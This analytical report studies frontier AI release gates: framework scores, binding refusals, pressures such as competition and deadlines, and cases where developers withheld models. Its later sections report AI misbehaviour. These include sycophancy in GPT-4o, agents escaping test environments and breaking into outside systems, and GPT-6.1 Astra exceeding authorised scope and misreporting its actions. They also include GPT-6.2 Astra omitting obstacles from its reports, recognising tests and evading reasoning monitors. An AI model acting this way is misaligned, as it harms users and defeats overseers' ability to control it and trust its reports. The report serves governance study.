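*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of what developers have promised. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Its standard for halting is that a developer should commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't achieve the safeguards that its own thresholds require.

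Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice across all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a limit, a company can promise to stop when the risk is unacceptable but never judge it to be unacceptable. The large gap in governance suggests that the firmest improvements are also among the easiest, since at least one company has already made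 most of them.

The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. A low score may partly reflect how young the field is. A high score doesn't guarantee that a policy will last, since Anthropic had the best score in December 2025 and replaced the policy two months later. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

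### Five ways to make a refusal binding

A developer that wants others to believe its refusals can try to raise the penalty for ignoring them or give up control of the decision.

| Device | What it costs to break | Who can change it | Has an AI developer used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Embarrassment, lost trust and perhaps a fine | The developer | Yes, at least twelve |
| Refusal by default | Somebody has to approve the release on the record | The developer | In part, including Google DeepMind and Magic |
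| A veto outside management | An open conflict with whoever holds it | Whoever controls the company's rules | In part, Anthropic |
| A conditional agreement between competitors | The others stop waiting too | Any party, by leaving | Only one-sided promises, by Anthropic |
| Money at stake | The amount deposited | Nobody, without the other party's consent | Apparently not |

Published criteria work only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken them. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Nobody could catch the company breaking that promise, because it depends on what its leaders believe. In the same essay, he promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. An evaluator inside the company could check this,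 but the promise is very modest, and well short of the legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Anthropic wants. Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Over the six generations of models he uses for illustration, the waits would add up to 84 days.

Anthropic now publishes non-binding safety goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. In October it finished one of them, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). This supports Karnofsky's view that setting achievable goals gets work done, but it doesn't show what the company would do about a goal that required it to stop.

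The main weakness of published criteria is that the company can rewrite them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it. It would help if changes took effect only after 90 days and never applied to a model already in testing. The company could still correct a bad rule, but not in time to release the model that the rule had just stopped. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, far less than a major launch is worth.

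Refusal by default is even easier to introduce. When a release needs a signature, the person who signs can't later claim that it happened because nobody objected. A developer could also enforce the default through its computer systems. In 2024, Anthropic planned to require approval from several people before anyone could gain access to a model's weights. A similar lock could prevent staff from moving a model to public servers until everyone required had approved. Executives could order engineers to remove the lock, but the engineers would know what they were being asked to do and could refuse or report it.

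Karnofsky's strongest objection to binding promises is that nobody can specify years in advance when a pause will be right. A company can address this by giving a veto to people outside management, which binds it only on who will decide. Anthropic does this in one case, requiring both its board and the Trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. However, the board has only to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it can remove the Trust's veto without the Trust's agreement. Requiring the Trust's consent to any change in its own powers would fix this. Williams and Freund suggest another simple step, a board vote before the release of any model above a certain level of capability.

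Agreements between competitors could reduce what a company loses by pausing. With the numbers above, a company that pauses alone loses 10, but if everyone pauses it loses only 3, less than the 4 it would lose by releasing. The agreement would then hold without a penalty. But suppose that releasing while the others waited brought in extra sales worth 2. The company would then lose only 2 by breaking the agreement and 3 by keeping it, so each member would have a reason to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the industry as facing this kind of problem.

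Anthropic's conditional promises are a one-sided version of such an agreement, and they are fragile. The promise to match careful competitors applies only if the company has strong evidence about all of them, so a single secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, there would be only a 41% chance of meeting the condition.

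In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Their statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and a lack of technical and governance tools for slowing down together. In September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. A mutual promise to pause would need more than this accord, including a way for each company to check that the others had stopped.

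Putting money at stake comes closest to Schelling's solution. A developer could deposit money with an independent trustee and lose it if it released a model despite a refusal. No AI developer appears to have done so. The deposit would have to be very large. In the example, the company would forfeit a deposit of 5 and release the model anyway. A deposit of 7 would be enough in normal times but not when a competitor was about to release a similar model, which is when the company would be most tempted to break its promise.

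The contract would also need a trigger that a court could recognise, such as the company releasing a model while its board's verdict was "no". That would be easy to establish, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether a company had "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The trustee also wouldn't have to judge whether the model was safe. But a large deposit would increase the pressure on the board, so the company would first need a board that it couldn't dismiss.

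## What pressures weaken a gate over time?

A gate can weaken suddenly, as when a developer dismisses its release board, or gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. The people who run it may accept slightly weaker evidence each time, until they approve models they would once have stopped. Much of the research on how this gradual weakening happens comes from other fields, including space flight, pollution control and drug regulation.

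### Competition

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how a race to build the first powerful AI would affect the racers' caution. There are $n$ teams, each with a capability $c$ drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

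A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by about $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing. But the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

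$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the chance of a disaster is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the level of precaution teams take. The chance is zero if $\mu$, the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race, is at least $en$, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams. More rivals make each team less careful because a team that will probably lose has less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues expect teams to reach this level of precaution gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others.

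They also derived the risk for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$, which means that capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
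| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals' capability makes the race more dangerous here, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually make it more dangerous too, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With $\mu = 5$ and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

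AI developers publish benchmark scores with most releases, so they are probably closer to the last column than to the first. The result concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety information. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also interfere with the trust that teams need to reach an agreement, an effect the model leaves out.

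The model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that there is a single winner and a single decision about safety, and that precautions only slow a team down, whereas a real developer can lose customers through an unsafe release. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster affects every firm equally.

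Theorists disagree about whether competitors would be more careful if the potential disaster were larger. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues they should be, because losing to a rival seems less bad compared with a worse disaster, which amounts to a lower $e$. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors may race however large the shared disaster is. The answer probably depends largely on what a company thinks its rivals will do if it waits.

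The best real-world evidence is Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which the company attributed mainly to competition. One company's explanation of its own conduct is limited evidence, but this one closely matches the pressure in the model.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, joint projects or mergers. A windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to share any enormous profits from AI, would have a similar effect, since the losers would get a share. In the table, halving the enmity between five uninformed teams cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Within a company, the staff who estimate a model's risk could work without hearing about competitors' launches. When a competitor launches, a company loses more by holding its own model back, but the launch isn't evidence about whether that model is safe.

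### Reversed burdens and tolerated anomalies

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints, because rubber stiffens in the cold. The company first recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F, and the forecast was far colder. NASA had already delayed the launch five times, and its officials objected that the engineers couldn't prove the O-rings would fail. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

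NASA in effect assumed that the Challenger launch was safe enough and asked the engineers with doubts to prove otherwise. Brian Russell, a programme manager at Thiokol, calls this an impossible burden of proof in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*. The engineers could show only that the cold was increasing the risk.

The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. They discussed the flights with heat-damaged O-rings, one of which had launched at 75°F, and this made temperature look unimportant. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was much more common in the cold. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of about twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is below 0.5%. That figure somewhat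 exaggerates the evidence, because the temperature cut-off was chosen after the fact, but the evidence is still strong enough that nobody should have launched at a much lower temperature without an explanation.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, concluded that the people who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's written advice, or the engineers' continued opposition. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. On this account, the main failure was poor communication.

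The sociologist Diane Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that she expected to find it in the Challenger launch decision too. Instead, she found that people had mostly followed NASA's procedures. The O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage, but when a flight came back safely with damaged O-rings, engineers and managers analysed the damage and judged it acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

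The shuttle programme's 24 safe flights before *Challenger*'s last launch were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. At 95% confidence, that record is compatible with losing as many as 12% of flights.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If the problem was communication, a developer should make sure that dissent reaches the person who signs the release, in the dissenter's own words. But if Vaughan is right, someone who has tolerated a fault for years may read the warning and still approve the release. A developer can guard against that by writing down in advance which anomalies block a release. Any exception should apply to only one release, so that the next team has to justify it again and can't cite the last release as proof that the fault is harmless.

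AI developers will face the same temptation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments several times, and the company responded by tightening its controls rather than accepting the escapes as normal. That response will be harder to sustain if escapes become common and most do no damage.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

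About half of the plants, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. The others no longer picked their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to them at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This modest reduction came from changing the auditors' incentives, not the pollution limits.

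Because the researchers assigned plants at random, the reform almost certainly caused the difference. But they changed several things at once, so the main results don't show how much came from the payment, the random assignment of auditors or the repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors also measured physical quantities against a legal limit, and a regulator could punish violations. An AI evaluator often has to judge whether a safeguard is good enough, and an honest "no" may have no legal consequence.

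Outside groups that assess frontier models can depend on a developer even when they don't take a fee. An evaluator that wants to be invited back, or to see the next model early, has a reason to be agreeable. The developer may also influence what the evaluator studies. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Allowing time for fixes is sensible when a finding could help attackers, but evaluators also need to be able to test things nobody has asked them to test. OpenAI later included conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. These measures address personal ties better than they address an organisation's need for access.

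Developers could copy most of the Gujarat design. They could all pay into a common fund that assigns qualified evaluators by lot, and a second team could repeat a random sample of each evaluator's tests. There are few qualified evaluators, so the lottery pool would be small at first, but the repeat tests need only a small team. An arrangement without financial independence is also possible. Aviation regulators, for example, let manufacturers' own employees certify some of the work under supervision.

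### Deadlines

In 1992, the US Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to targets for how quickly it reviewed drugs. By 2008, it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got new drugs much sooner, which was the purpose of the targets.

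Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked what happened to the drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline. They published their answer in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) quotes Carpenter's summary of the results. Compared with other drugs, those approved just before a deadline were:

- two to three times as likely to leave the market later because of safety concerns
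- two to seven times as likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label
- twice as likely to need changes in manufacturing

The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter acknowledged mistakes and published revised numbers, but said the FDA's own records also had errors and the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the revised data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of later being flagged for a severe safety problem.

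That is only about 13 drugs, so chance alone makes the underlying rate uncertain, between roughly 9% and 24%. Moving a few drugs from one group to the other could change the comparison considerably. The drugs also weren't randomly assigned to deadlines. Difficult applications take longer to review, so they are more likely to be unresolved when a deadline approaches, and some of these drugs might have caused problems no matter when the FDA approved them. The study is decent evidence that deadlines and later problems are correlated, but weaker evidence that the deadlines caused the problems.

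Deadlines could plausibly weaken drug review, however, because a reviewer who still has doubts on the last day must either settle them quickly or miss the target. Harvard News Office (2008) quotes Carpenter as saying that many approvals came "right up against the deadline". According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues argued that the FDA could review drugs just as efficiently by relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines".

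A deployment gate needs deadlines because holds have to expire, but the developer can choose what happens when a deadline arrives. A deadline adds pressure to release if the company has already announced a launch, but encourages more careful preparation if an unfinished review results in refusal. The safest order is to finish the review before setting a public launch date. A developer could also record how close each approval came to its deadline and later check whether approvals made near the deadline led to more incidents, the comparison Carpenter and his colleagues made.

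### Good numbers and vague warnings

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

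OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that had passed its review. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' unease, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

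The user trial was not fully independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more agreeable, and then judged the update partly by the same kind of rating. This is a version of training a model on the gate's own tests. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, so the trial couldn't reveal that the model had become too agreeable.

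It's easy to overrate the testers in hindsight. People who look for problems all day will often feel that something is off, and a company that blocked an update every time they felt this way would release very few. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. Their unease then raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to 25%. That justifies a short hold, though not a refusal, while someone asks the testers what is bothering them and builds a test for it. A developer that keeps a record of its testers' warnings can replace these invented numbers with real ones.

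OpenAI announced several changes:

- it would formally treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good
- it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- it would give more weight to hands-on testing
- in some cases, it would let volunteers try a model before launch

OpenAI's promise to block releases based on qualitative evidence matters most, because the company had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and a bad result did not directly stop a release. The promise doesn't specify how strong a warning has to be, so it still depends on someone being willing to delay a popular update because a colleague is uneasy.

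### The cost of speaking up

Colleagues will raise such doubts only if they think it's safe. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for better whistleblower protection. They argued in an open letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), that "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

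OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, and it has not published the details. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

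Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, he tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing its policies for the investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. They wrote that he removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three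 denied being the source of a press leak about Astra.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. People may break a rule while doing useful safety work, especially if the rule is new or unclear. A company also has good reasons to enforce confidentiality, since it can't give outside evaluators deep access if it doesn't trust its own staff with secrets.

The dismissals could affect colleagues even if OpenAI is in the right. Korbak and colleagues write that former co-workers have become afraid to speak because nobody knows what is now allowed. There is no independent measure of that fear, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral witnesses. But an employee who hears that OpenAI fired the main contact for an outside evaluator, and doesn't hear which rule he broke, could reasonably decide to contact evaluators less. The three also worried in their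 letter that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it chose METR as one of its embedded assessors.

The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help under either account. Employees would know what they could share, and the company could point to the rule when someone broke it. A developer could also require a board committee or an independent investigator to review any dismissal of someone who works on the gate before the dismissal takes effect. The reviewer could see the confidential evidence without publishing it. This would delay some justified dismissals, but the company could suspend the person's access in the meantime.

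### Which pressures have the best evidence

| Pressure, from strongest evidence to weakest | Best evidence | Field | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who depend on the company | Randomised experiment | Pollution control | Several reforms at once |
| Deadlines | Comparison of approved drugs | Drug regulation | Few cases, disputed data, no random assignment |
| Reversed burdens and tolerated anomalies | Detailed investigation of one disaster | Space flight | One case, with competing explanations |
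| Good numbers over vague warnings | One release that the company called a mistake | AI | One case, in the company's own words |
| Competition | A mathematical model and Anthropic's explanation of its policy change | AI | No test of the model against data |
| The cost of speaking up | Conflicting accounts of three dismissals | AI | No agreed facts and no measure of the effect |

The three best-supported findings come from outside AI. Applying them to a deployment gate assumes that AI evaluators and managers respond to money, deadlines and faults they have seen before much as auditors, drug reviewers and rocket engineers do. That seems likely, because the pressures act on people rather than the technology, but nobody has tested it with a randomised experiment at an AI company.

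Ranking the six pressures by potential damage would give a different order. The evidence on competition is weak, partly because nobody can run an experiment on an industry, but competition may well be the most important pressure, since it also tightens deadlines and makes holds more expensive. A frontier developer can act on the better-supported findings first because remedies such as repeating a sample of an evaluator's tests, or putting an expiry date on every exception, would cost it very little.

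## When have AI developers held a model back, and what happened next?

Despite these pressures, developers have sometimes kept a finished model from the public or stopped work on an unfinished one. The best-documented cases are:

| Case | Who decided | Reason | Written rule | What the developer withheld | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI | Fear of fake news, impersonation and spam | No threshold | The three larger of four versions | Full release in November 2019 |
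| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | A leap in hacking ability | Apparently none | Access for the general public | General release of a model of the same class in June |
| First training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Weak containment and Astra's possible Critical cyber skills | Preparedness Framework, for Astra | Some training and testing, and Astra's release | Release of Astra on September 3 |
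| Second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Weak containment | Apparently none | Training, testing and staff use of the most capable models | Restart on October 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | Worse results than its predecessor on two tests of behaviour | No public pass mark | The release planned for October | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, which was less than a tenth the size of the largest. It published the next two in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention.

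OpenAI had not specified what evidence would end its hold on GPT-2. The lack of known misuse was a weak reason for the final release, because a modest amount of machine-written propaganda would have been hard to notice. The hold was also losing its effect, because two graduate students at Brown University had published their own copy of the largest model in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 turned out to be mostly harmless, so the hold was probably a false block, but it cost OpenAI little because the company wasn't yet selling its models.

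### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar tool. The decision seems to have been voluntary. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause two months earlier, and nothing in its published policy clearly required it to restrict a model because of its hacking skills.

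The research group Epoch AI later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If other developers stayed on the trend, restricting the model could give defenders a head start of about seven months at most. Defenders got much less, because on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

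Restricted access can also be a commercial product. OpenAI had started a programme for vetted security organisations in February, backed by $10 million in credits, according to the news site Claw Times. A company that limits a model to approved customers may therefore lose little, and it may gain a reputation for having something too powerful to sell openly. But Epoch AI's finding suggests that Anthropic's concern had a real basis.

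### The two training pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its models got around limits on what they could access. In August, the company also could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber skills. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune (2026).

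The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow work on Astra, but the company's two-week pause also covered other models. OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It is encouraging that the company did more than its written rule clearly required, but outsiders can't use a rule to predict a voluntary pause.

The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. It covered staff use of the most advanced models as well as training, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. OpenAI gave these conditions for resuming work, or described these changes when it did:

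| What OpenAI stopped | Conditions or changes |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks in August | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| Many of Astra's training and testing jobs | Each job had to meet the new security rules, with safety research moving first |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs, checks of the safeguards and "more evidence of alignment" |
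| Training, testing and staff use of the most capable models in September | Tighter security and no live internet access during training |

Most of these conditions describe work that engineers can finish and others can check. The condition for the largest run is much vaguer, because OpenAI didn't specify how much evidence of alignment would be enough. In November, OpenAI announced that METR would look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. That may be the run it had put on hold, but OpenAI hasn't made this clear publicly.

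Some of the changes will keep costing money. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. A permanent expense like this is arguably better evidence of a changed policy than a two-week stop. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new training environment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several ways the models found through its barriers. Finding these weaknesses suggests that the testing was good, but also that more may remain.

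A developer that sees no need to pause may change its mind by its next model. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Just over three months later, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The new models would be more capable, so the delay doesn't prove that Anthropic's earlier view was wrong.

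### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. People had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

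Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model would go beyond its original instructions without checking back.

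Exceeding instructions and misreporting are worse together. If a model honestly reports that it exceeded its instructions, the user can undo the damage and set tighter limits. If it misreports what it did, the user may never learn that anything went wrong. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour may have had the same cause, since a model that keeps going when blocked will finish more tasks but also break more rules.

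OpenAI does not appear to have published the scores or the pass mark, so outsiders can't check whether the failure was as narrow as "didn't quite" suggests. It is also unclear which written rule applied. The capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern abilities that could cause severe harm, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior. After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and this cancellation is the clearest public sign that the promise was serious. Jain explained the decision, but the framework gives the final choice to the chief executive or a delegate.

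Outside experts mostly approved of the halt. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called the decision a small step and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Both had little information, and Barez pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope.

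Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone was debating the decision, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is fair, but any brake can fail occasionally, so carmakers work to standards for how well brakes must perform, and outsiders can test a car against them. OpenAI has not published its standard, so no one outside the company can test a model against it. Baronchelli acknowledged that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

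### How did GPT-6.2 Astra meet the standard?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after it confirmed the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, especially on tests in which the model worked as an agent. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work.

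OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions. Its replacement was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, but OpenAI released it. The replacement's fault may have been much milder, or OpenAI may have considered leaving out an obstacle less serious than misreporting an action. Better results on other tests may have outweighed the fault, or OpenAI may have relaxed its standard. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing all three models' scores on both tests, the pass mark, and the date it set that mark.

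Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had matched GPT-6 Astra on every test, the results would be weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI found that the new model showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz also expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder over time, so he thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is falling behind.

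If each new model only has to be about as good as the last one released, the standard keeps every fault that OpenAI has already accepted. Mowshowitz considered GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" already. The standard can also fall a little with each release, and these declines can add up, much as small increases in marginal risk do.

The best public evidence of a model being fixed before release comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on October 26. It switched off different safeguards to see what each contributed. With the separate biological filters disabled, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings to OpenAI on October 30 and had updated versions by November 6. The corrected model refused every such request.

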